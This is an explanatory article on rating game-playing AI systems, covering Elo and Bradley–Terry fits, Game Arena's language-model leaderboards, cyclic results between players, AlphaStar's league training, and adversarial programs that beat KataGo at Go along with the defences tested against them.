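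Soft Condorcet Optimization, a more recent voting-based method, still gives each player a number but looks for an order that contradicts as few results as possible. In the 300 games of the three-player example, the order 1, 2, 3 contradicts 100 results and Elo's order contradicts 110. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soft Condorcet Optimization did better than Elo on data from Atari games, but that Elo was a reliable baseline throughout. Elo's known failures are therefore a reason to check whether the gaps add up before trusting a rating, but they don't imply that the gaps usually fail to add up.

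### Rating language models by games

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, rate language models on Game Arena, where the models play games against one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced Game Arena in August 2025 as an alternative to fixed tests, which models may have seen in training, and to human judges, whose preferences are subjective. It also stated that specialised programs such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model, so a model can top the chess list without being strong compared with chess programs.

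In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models plays 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour. A Bradley–Terry fit to the results gives the ratings, with the lowest-rated model set at 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 1,325 points, Gemini 3 Flash Preview 1,297 and OpenAI's o3 1,009, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview should score about 54% against Flash and 86% against o3. Its rating is not comparable with a human player's 1,325, because zero is the level of the weakest model.

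A rating means little without its scale. Chessdom, a chess news site, gave o3's estimated human rating as 1,686 after the first Game Arena chess event. The same model has 1,009 points on the scale with the weakest model at 0, and 164.5 on the November 2026 scale that combines ten games. The gaps between models' ratings are more stable. Chessdom's figures put o3 291 points above Grok, for a predicted score of 84%, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' figures put it 236 points above Grok 4, for a predicted score of 80%.

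The researchers also estimate human-scale ratings by playing the models against Stockfish at several strength settings whose ratings are roughly known. They warn that these estimates are less reliable for models rated outside the range of those settings.

A chess rating from Game Arena depends on making legal moves as well as good ones. The models receive the position and the earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and a model loses the game if it fails to give a legal move in four attempts. Weaker models make more illegal moves as games go on. The models also kept playing the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a second test that starts from 20 different openings, which produced a similar overall ranking.

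In poker, Game Arena measures average winnings per hand instead of fitting Elo ratings, but the choice of opponents still matters. Grok 4 came third of ten models although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its total came from large wins in favourable pairings, such as the one with GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. It might well have finished lower in a pool without the weakest players.

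The models' ranking also changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in chess but finished eighth in poker, where it lost money overall.

Werewolf needs another method, because eight players with secret roles form two unequal teams. A model's ordinary rating would partly depend on whether it drew the role that wins more often. Google's "Equilibrium Rating" for this game comes from a game-theoretic method that uses the results of about 31,000 games to estimate how much each model adds in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, lowered its team's chances when it played the Seer, a villager who secretly learns other players' roles.

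The November 2026 leaderboard combines ten games into one rating for each of 39 models. Plomecka and colleagues fit a single Bradley–Terry model to 147,015 contests, weighted so that each game has the same total influence. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. With a 63-point lead, Carbon is expected to score about 59% against Argon on average across the ten games, but its score in any one game may be higher or lower.

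Suppose one model scores 90% against another in chess and 50% in poker. With equal weights its average is 70%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 147 points, but a forecast of 70% is wrong for both games. The first release of the leaderboard also combined different strengths into similar ratings. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart, although Opus 5 did better in the board games other than chess and Sol did better at poker and bargaining. The separate ratings would be more useful to someone choosing between them for one kind of task.

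To keep the scale steady when new models arrive, the researchers hold the average rating of a group of older, unaltered models constant. Individual ratings can still move. GPT-5.5, for example, led the first release with 310.6 points but had fallen to 283.6 by November. A saved model does not get weaker, so the drop must come from something else, such as new opponents, additional games or changes to the software that connects some models to the games.

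Game Arena's schedule could also affect the ratings. To save money, the scheduler stops matching two models once the results show with enough confidence which is better. Pairs within 40 points of each other play about 96% of the maximum number of games, and pairs at least 500 points apart play about 16%. Close pairings therefore have more influence on the fit. If the true gaps were additive, this would change only the precision of the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues' result implies that otherwise it can change the ratings themselves.

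Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played one another. Using 1,462 of the 6,120 games, the scheduler produced almost the same ranking and found the same top five every time. Randomly selecting the same number of games from each pair of models found the same top five only about half the time. The scheduler therefore seems to change the chess ranking little, but they have not made the same comparison with full results for the other nine types of game.

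They also combined the ten games in six other ways. Roughly 96% to 97% of model pairs stayed in the same order, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five. The broad ranking therefore does not depend much on the formula, though a difference of a few places might.

Each rating's 95% interval extends about seven points either way. This accounts for chance in the game results, but not for the possibility that one number describes a model's strength poorly. The researchers list the assumption of a single, transitive strength as a limitation, and say that the ratings hold only for this set of models and games. The ratings also don't measure how far the best model is from perfect play.

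## When beating the last champion does not mean being stronger

Concluding that the winner of a gating match is stronger than all earlier champions assumes transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. A player who keeps switching to whatever beats their last choice goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better.

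### Splitting results into ratings and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define the two extremes exactly. Let φ(v, w) be player v's advantage over player w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). They call a game transitive if every player has a rating f and

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" calls a game transitive if each player can be given a rating so that one player's advantage over another equals the difference between their ratings. This additivity is stricter than ordinary transitivity. The paper calls a game cyclic if every player's advantage, averaged over all opponents, is zero, so that wins against some opponents always come with losses to others. It proves that every game of the kind it studies is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

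Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split a table of win rates in this way using only averages. Using Elo points, the steps are:

1. Convert each win rate into the lead that it implies.
2. Rate each player by its average lead over everyone in the table, counting zero against itself.
3. Subtract the difference between two players' ratings from the actual lead. What remains is the cyclic part.

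For Lanctot and colleagues' example, in which A's lead over C is far larger than the other two leads imply, this gives:

| Pair | Actual lead | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 35 | 146 | −111 |
| B over C | 14 | 125 | −111 |
| A over C | 382 | 271 | +111 |

A Bradley–Terry fit gives different rating gaps because it matches total scores rather than average leads. These players do not form a cycle, because A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The cyclic part is the part of the results that the ratings don't explain, and it produces a cycle only when it outweighs the rating part.

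Ratings can explain the results exactly only if the leads around every group of three (A over B, B over C, and C over A) add up to zero. Here the sum is 35 + 14 − 382 = −333, so ratings cannot explain these results exactly.

### A circle of champions

Suppose B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each in 60% of games, and training always produces the player that beats the current champion. A candidate with a true win rate of 60% passes AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate about 98% of the time. B therefore replaces A, C replaces B, and a new copy of A replaces C. The gate can keep accepting candidates forever, even though every third promotion makes the champion a copy of A again.

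A 60% score corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points. If someone rated each champion only from the match that promoted it, A would be rated 211 points above its earlier self after three promotions, and would be expected to score 77% against an identical player. After 30 promotions, the apparent gain would be about 2,100 points.

In a full round robin, each player scores 60% against one opponent and 40% against the other, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings summarise their overall results fairly but wrongly predict an even score in every pairing. Longer matches would not fix these errors, because luck did not cause them.

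Real training may combine cycling with progress. Suppose each new version also gains g points in true strength over the last. It then leads its predecessor by 70 + g points and the version before that by 2g − 70. If g is 20, C leads B by 90 points but trails A by 30. If g is 50, C leads B by 120 and A by 30. The cycle disappears once the gain per step exceeds 35 points, half the cyclic effect, so cycles are most likely to show late in training, when gains are small. Even without a cycle, ratings from successive matches would still overstate each gain by 70 points.

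### How cyclic real games are

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses players that each have an identity number and communicate it by the order in which they fill their own half of the board. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, and the listed loser can resign. The table can contain any results, including one huge cycle. Even noughts and crosses allows any table of results between 47 such players.

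These strategies are contrived and weak, and people are unlikely to play them. For more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues propose that a game's strategies are arranged like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling at that level. There are few ways to lose to everybody and few ways to play extremely well, but there are many styles in between, each of which beats some others and loses to others. In chess and Go, the cycles end at the very top, because nobody can beat a perfect player over a pair of games with the colours reversed.

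To test the idea, the researchers built about 1,000 players for each of several small games by varying their search depth and random choices, and included some that tried to lose. They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of players that no other player beats on average. The players in this mixture form the top cluster. Removing them and repeating the process gives each lower cluster. Rock, paper and scissors form one cluster of three, while players in a strict order form clusters of one. The clusters were largest at middling skill in all nine real games studied, including StarCraft II, for which the researchers used players from an existing training run. But they tested Go on a 3-by-3 board, which is weak evidence about the full game.

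Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games from two chess servers. They treated each narrow range of ratings as a single player and counted three-way cycles between the ranges. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700 and became rarer above and below those ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

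The chess study averages over many people in each rating range, so it cannot detect cycles between individuals. Where two ranges had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the score Elo predicts. That score always favours the higher-rated side, which makes cycles rarer. Fewer people have very high or very low ratings, so the filled-in scores may explain part of the narrowing at both ends.

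There is also some evidence from Go programs. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, examined seven versions of an early AlphaGo that used different combinations of rollouts, policy network and value network. They found no cycle among these versions, but one appeared when they added Zen, an older commercial program:

| Pairing | Actual score | Elo prediction |
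|---|---|---|
| Value-network version against policy-network version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value-network version | 60% | 42% |

Balduzzi and colleagues' Elo predictions were wrong about the winner in two of the three pairings. When they gave each program two extra numbers to describe the cyclic part, the predictions were right in all three, though a model with more numbers to adjust should fit the same results better. Luck may also have contributed to the cycle. Some other pairings in the data had between 63 and 133 games, and over 63 games a 60% score is only about 1.6 standard errors above even. These versions also differ in their parts, so their results are weak evidence about successive checkpoints from one run.

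The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) includes an α-Rank ranking of 56 checkpoints from AlphaZero's chess training. The top three came 99.4%, 93.9% and 98.7% of the way through training, in that order. All of the top eight came from the last 14% of training, so later checkpoints were generally better, but not in strict order. In α-Rank's model, the population spent only 39% of its time on the top checkpoint, but would have spent close to 100% there if that checkpoint had clearly beaten all the others. The best checkpoints therefore either beat one another in cycles or were too close in strength to separate.

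### Why AlphaGo Zero's progress could still be smooth

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning "progressed smoothly throughout training". This is consistent with Go having vast cycles, because training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search and a well-designed network start a program fairly high up the spinning top, where there are fewer styles to cycle through. In a simplified model, they prove that a program will keep improving if each new version beats every member of a pool of opponents at least as large as the widest layer the program still has to climb through. Near the tip, a single opponent may be enough, as in ordinary self-play. AlphaGo Zero also improved quickly for most of its run, and large gains in strength can outweigh a cyclic effect.

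The evidence for smooth progress is a graph of Elo ratings, which cannot show the cyclic part of the results. An old checkpoint can beat a newer one even when the curve is rising, and ELF OpenGo's ratings from successive matches did miss a decline. But cycling alone cannot explain AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win against AlphaGo Lee, a program that had no part in its training.

### What a pool of past versions adds

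Passing a gate against one opponent is good evidence that the candidate beats that opponent under the conditions of the match. The result is evidence about other opponents only to the extent that the game is transitive. A gate against a pool of past champions tests whether the candidate does better against them on average, and can detect a return to an old strategy.

In the circle of champions, testing each candidate against a pool of past champions would stop the cycling after one promotion. B faces only A, scores 60% and passes. C then has to play both, and scores 60% against B and 40% against A, for an average of 50%. Over 400 games split equally between them, C has only about a 2% chance of passing a 55% threshold.

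The result depends on which programs are in the pool. If the pool contains A and five near-copies of B, C's average rises to 57% and C passes about three times in four, although it still loses to A. The gate could require a minimum score against every opponent, but each pairing would then need enough games of its own. With 20 past champions and 400 games against each, one candidate would need 8,000 games, more than AlphaGo Zero played against itself between checkpoints.

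In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, tested how much it helps to train against more past champions. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The last one running wins. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and alter warriors. In each round they searched for a warrior that did as well as possible against the last K champions, and the best one they found became the next champion.

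The researchers counted groups of three champions in which each beat the next in a circle. Raising K from 1 to 10 cut these cycles by 77%. But champions improved on average even with K at 1, when new warriors trained against only the last champion. The researchers tested champions against 317 human-written warriors that the search had not used as opponents, and the share that a champion beat or drew with rose over the rounds for every K they tried. This was not a direct test of a pool gate, because new warriors had no threshold to pass and fought the earlier champions all at once in the same memory.

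Another of their experiments shows that a warrior evolved to beat one opponent can still lose to most others. They ran a separate search for a warrior to beat each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting warriors beat or drew with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9% on average.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players build armies at the same time and see only part of what the other is doing. Many types of army beat one type and lose to another. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its StarCraft program, describes how an agent in self-play can forget how to beat its earlier versions and end up "chasing its tail".

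One remedy is fictitious self-play, where each new agent trains against an equal mixture of all previous ones. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium if each new agent is the best possible response to the mixture it trained against. DeepMind found that the method did not produce strong enough agents for StarCraft. Past versions are all trained to beat every opponent, so they may never expose a particular weakness in the new agent.

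Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore trained a league of 12 agents with different jobs:

- **Three main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone. They played themselves and past members of the league, and met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- **Three main exploiters** played only the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
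- **Six league exploiters** played past members of the whole league and looked for weaknesses that many of them shared.

The league regularly saved copies of its agents as new opponents, and after 44 days it had created almost 900 players. The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, and the researchers reset them from time to time so they would find new ways to attack.

Smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, show that an agent can forget how to beat its past versions without much effect on its rating. Against a fixed set of test opponents, an agent trained by ordinary self-play reached a rating of 1,519. An agent that also trained against past versions reached 1,540, which predicts that it would score only 53% against the first. The researchers also measured each agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against. Averaged over training, this was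 about 70% for the agent that also played past versions and 46% for the ordinary self-play agent, which typically lost to at least one past version more often than it won.

Playing only against an equal mixture of past versions also reduced forgetting, but the agent's rating was about 400 points lower after the same amount of training. Presumably, many of its games were against weak opponents from which it could learn little more. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

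The full league's main agents reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. They also trained on human games, so the league does not fully explain their strength. Main exploiters did worse against them as training went on, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses. This evidence is only as good as the exploiters' ability to find weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained with specific goals are much better at this than AlphaStar's were.

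### Choosing opponents from the table of results

Developers can use the results to decide which opponents matter, instead of assigning jobs to agents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a family of methods from 2017, match all the agents in a pool against one another, calculate a mixture of them from the results, and train a new agent to beat that mixture. The new agent joins the pool, and the process repeats.

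In the version that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, the mixture is the Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the next agent is paper. Paper beats rock, so the mixture becomes all paper, and the next agent is scissors. With all three in the pool, the mixture is a third of each. No new agent can beat that on average, so the process stops instead of cycling. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture is that agent alone, and the method becomes ordinary self-play.

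If this method were used as a gate, the candidate would have to beat the mixture instead of the last champion. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any agent that beats the mixture adds something no mixture of the existing agents could reproduce. The method assumes that the table of results is accurate and that training can find a good response whenever one exists. In two highly cyclic games about dividing up resources, all three PSRO methods they tested beat the final agent from ordinary self-play. When they used the pool of all self-play agents instead of only the final one, the gap shrank in one game, and in the other the pool slightly outperformed two of the PSRO methods.

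Nash averaging rates each player by its average lead against the same kind of mixture. If a second copy of C is added to the circle of champions, A gains an opponent it beats and B gains one it loses to. A simple average of leads then puts A 35 points above B, but Nash averaging splits C's share of the mixture between the two copies and still rates everyone equal.

However, Nash averaging can also hide progress. If each version in the circle is truly 30 points stronger than the one before, C still loses to A, and all three get the same rating. Once the gain passes 35 points, C beats both the others and becomes the whole mixture. A is then rated almost level with C, while B is rated about 105 points lower, even though B leads A by about 105 points in games between them. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the results can make the equilibrium jump, and that the method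 is only as good as the data.

Neither method can account for opponents missing from the table. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Anyone who saw only games between rock and paper would conclude that rock is useless, because those games don't include scissors, which rock beats.

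## Champions with hidden weaknesses and the distance from perfect play

A champion can beat every program in its pool and still lose to an opponent outside it. Researchers have trained such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo looks very different under each of three standards. The figure for exploitability comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023).

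| Standard | What it measures | KataGo in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against usual opponents | Results against other strong players | Far above the best humans |
| Exploitability | Results against the opponent best suited to beat it | Lost 97% of its games to a program trained to beat it |
| Agreement with perfect play | How often it gives away the result a position allows | Unknown, because nobody has solved Go on a full-size board |

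A gating match measures only the win rate against usual opponents, and usually against just one of them.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a player π is

exploitability(π) = (the highest average result any opponent can get against π) − v

where v is the value of the game, the result that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players swap colours after each game, v is 0. A player that no opponent can beat on average then has an exploitability of 0, and a player that some opponent always beats has an exploitability of 1.

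Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against opponents who choose at random, this player breaks even. An opponent who always picks paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Picking all three equally often would reduce it to 0, but that player would only break even against someone who always picks rock, so a player who is hard to exploit isn't necessarily good at beating weak players.

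A Go program that always makes the same move in the same position has an exploitability of 1 if an opponent can lead it into a losing mistake whichever colour the opponent plays, even if the program rarely makes mistakes in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses because no program plays full-size Go perfectly. They wanted to know how hard it was to find one, so they recorded how much computing their attack needed as well as its win rate. They would not have counted beating KataGo by training a better Go player for longer.

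A Go program's exploitability is the average result the best possible opponent would get against it, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Nobody can calculate that opponent, but any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability. One opponent won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, for an average result of 0.973 − 0.027, so KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.95.

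Poker researchers had already found a large gap between competition results and exploitability. Because poker players hide their cards, the safest strategy is a balanced random mixture of actions, and a program that gets the balance wrong can lose heavily to an opponent who knows how to exploit it. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2017) searched for good replies to strong competition programs, which gave a lower bound on the programs' exploitability, and found them highly exploitable. A competition may not reveal this, because a program can win by playing soundly against opponents that don't look for its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues could not use the same search, which relies on rules of thumb specific to poker, so they trained an opponent instead.

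### Training against a frozen champion

Wang and colleagues call the opponent an adversary. They trained it much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, with a few changes:

1. They froze KataGo, so that it could not learn from its losses.
2. The adversary started with a random network and played its games against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to copy it.
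3. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could show KataGo's network any position and read the output, but had no access to the weights.
4. It first played early, weak checkpoints of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later checkpoints, and then to versions with more search.

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It took a small corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, far ahead by the way humans count, passed, and the adversary passed too, ending the game. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them before counting. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which KataGo was trained and set up to use, leave them on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for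 neither player. KataGo therefore got almost nothing for its large area, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

After training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, this adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched with eight simulations per move, the adversary won only 15%. It raised that to 88% by also simulating KataGo's search within its own, which took far more computation.

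Wang and colleagues fixed this by prohibiting KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both did. Wang and colleagues describe the two as about equally strong. But if 45.6% were the patched version's true win rate, it would pass AlphaGo Zero's gate less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the gate would have kept the version that loses to the passing trick.

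### The ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo evaluates which stones are safe, and never used the passing trick.

The adversary first makes a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling in the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as a human amateur would, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often falls only a move before it loses the ring.

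More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move throughout. At 10 million simulations per move, KataGo would need over an hour for each move even on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

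The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. An Elo calculation based only on its games against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above a program that can beat the best professionals. The results form a cycle that, unlike the cycles among players of similar strength, includes both a novice and one of the strongest programs in the world.

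Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues had independently trained a similar adversary against a copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of games when the copy used no search and 65% when the copy used 800 simulations per move. Go players also knew of openings and long capturing sequences that some programs handled badly. In a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack, one of the researchers claimed only that theirs was the first exploit they knew of to consistently beat top programs with substantial search without repeating particular sequences of moves.

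### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On an online Go server, he beat a top-ranked KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games. In the other game he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the same program after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

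The attack also works on programs the adversary never trained against. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 simulations per move, and won six of nine games when it used 4,096. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. One of the researchers pointed out in the blog discussion that a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would be in roughly the top 250. The adversary loses to novices, so its few wins are good evidence that the other programs share the flaw. Others have since used the attack against more programs, including FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent.

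### Why self-play did not find the flaw

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the same discussion. A Go player captures a group by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. Such a network could count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This gives correct totals for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, a total can travel round to where it started and the same liberties can be counted again, which makes the group look safer than it is.

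Wu supported this explanation with edited positions. When he broke the ring but kept the rest of the position similar, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right. He also estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a network that handles them badly loses very little in training.

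When such a ring does appear in self-play, both sides evaluate it as safe because they use the same network. The player who could capture it doesn't try, and its owner may well win, so the result seems to confirm the mistaken evaluation.

A gating match has the same problem, because the candidate has usually learned from the champion's games and shares its blind spots. Even a candidate that had overcome the blind spot for large rings would gain almost nothing in the match. Suppose a large ring decides one game in 1,000, and the improved candidate wins all of those games and half of the rest. Its win rate is then 50.05%. That advantage would equal two standard errors only after about 4 million games, and a 400-game match would probably not contain a single such ring. Against the adversary, the same improvement could raise the program's win rate from 3% to nearly 100%.

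Testing against a pool of past champions would not help much either if they all had the flaw. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo also badly misjudged rings, so even a pool of programs from separate projects might not have exposed it. Finding the flaw took an opponent that was rewarded for beating KataGo in particular and did not play like KataGo.

### Three defences

Once people know about a weakness, they can train a program to resist it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They checked each defence against the original adversary, then trained new adversaries to beat the defended program.

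In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. He later added more positions, raising the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 simulations. It still attacked a ring, but the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side, according to *Early adversarial training*, another of the project's pages.

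Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its strength in ordinary Go.

If convolutional networks caused the flaw, another design might avoid it. The researchers trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The project's *Vision transformer* page describes the program as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 simulations per move.

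All three defences worked much better against the old attack than against a new one. The figures for retrained adversaries come from a longer version of the paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024):

| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | Retrained adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 0% | 75% at 4,096 simulations; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine repeated rounds | A few per cent at most | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
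| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 |

The retrained adversaries in the table all attack rings, but the shapes inside the rings differ. A person who can defend against one of these variations can almost certainly defend against them all. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what the rings have in common.

One new adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a place where the rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recapturing. This brings one of the adversary's lost groups back to life. The attack, which doesn't involve rings, beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, but it did worse when KataGo searched more.

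The defences did make attacks harder. Two further adversaries, trained separately against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 simulations but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. They may have needed more training, since the original adversary made little progress for a long time before it suddenly improved. Still, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. The main difficulty is the amount of computing needed to find the attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

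The transformer's result suggests that convolutional networks aren't the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way gains little from exploring unusual positions. They haven't isolated self-play as the cause, though. The transformer program also differed from KataGo in size and amount of training, and a much deeper transformer might do better.

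Protecting the program against the attack made it weaker in ordinary play. After the nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from when both used 4,096 simulations per move, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. A gate would almost certainly reject it. But the older network lost 97% of its games to the original adversary, while the new program lost 59% to the best adversary found for it. The choice between them depends on whether ordinary or hostile opponents matter more.

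### Newer networks and other games

Combining convolutional and transformer networks may reduce the flaw. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a small convolutional network and a mixed one on the same human games. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of these games and the mixed one in 24%. This is a clear improvement on those positions, but the researchers did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and retrained adversaries defeated the earlier defences.

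KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks of their own. The Go analysis service AI Sensei, in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are gains in ordinary strength, and the vision transformer remained vulnerable to the ring attack, so the change of network is not enough reason to think the attack has stopped working.

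Training against a varied group of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league or PSRO, is another possible remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of both methods in a two-player fighting game. They produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained exploiter eventually beat each of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

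### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it consistently. Its author compares the ring attack to preparing for a chess match against former world champion Magnus Carlsen. If a player used a computer to find a flaw in one of Carlsen's favourite openings and then won, nobody would say the computer had beaten Carlsen. On this view, it doesn't matter where the winner's knowledge came from.

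One critic in the discussion replied that people were carrying out a strategy found by a KataGo-style training run with a large computing budget. The critic suggested that with enough such help, the person is no longer really the one winning. The post's author returned to the chess example, arguing that nobody can memorise every winning line, so a player preparing with a computer would have to learn general tactics from it and work out how to apply them in different positions. The author thought that playing chess consists of little else, and doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit in this way.

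People who call KataGo superhuman rely on its results against ordinary strong play. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 simulations per move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Programs of this kind have beaten professionals for years, and players who don't know the ring attack have little chance against them in an even game.

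In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two, according to 권's report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game plus extra time for each move. In the second game, which he won by 4.5 points, Shin planned to settle much of the board early and protect his lead. Three games are too few to measure the gap in ordinary strength, and winning with these advantages is not evidence that Shin would win on equal terms.

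The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what "superhuman" means. The blog post's author judges KataGo by its results against people who know its weakness, a standard close to exploitability. The other side judges it by its win rate against its usual opponents. Wang and colleagues use the word in this second sense, so they can call KataGo superhuman in the title of a paper about beating it.

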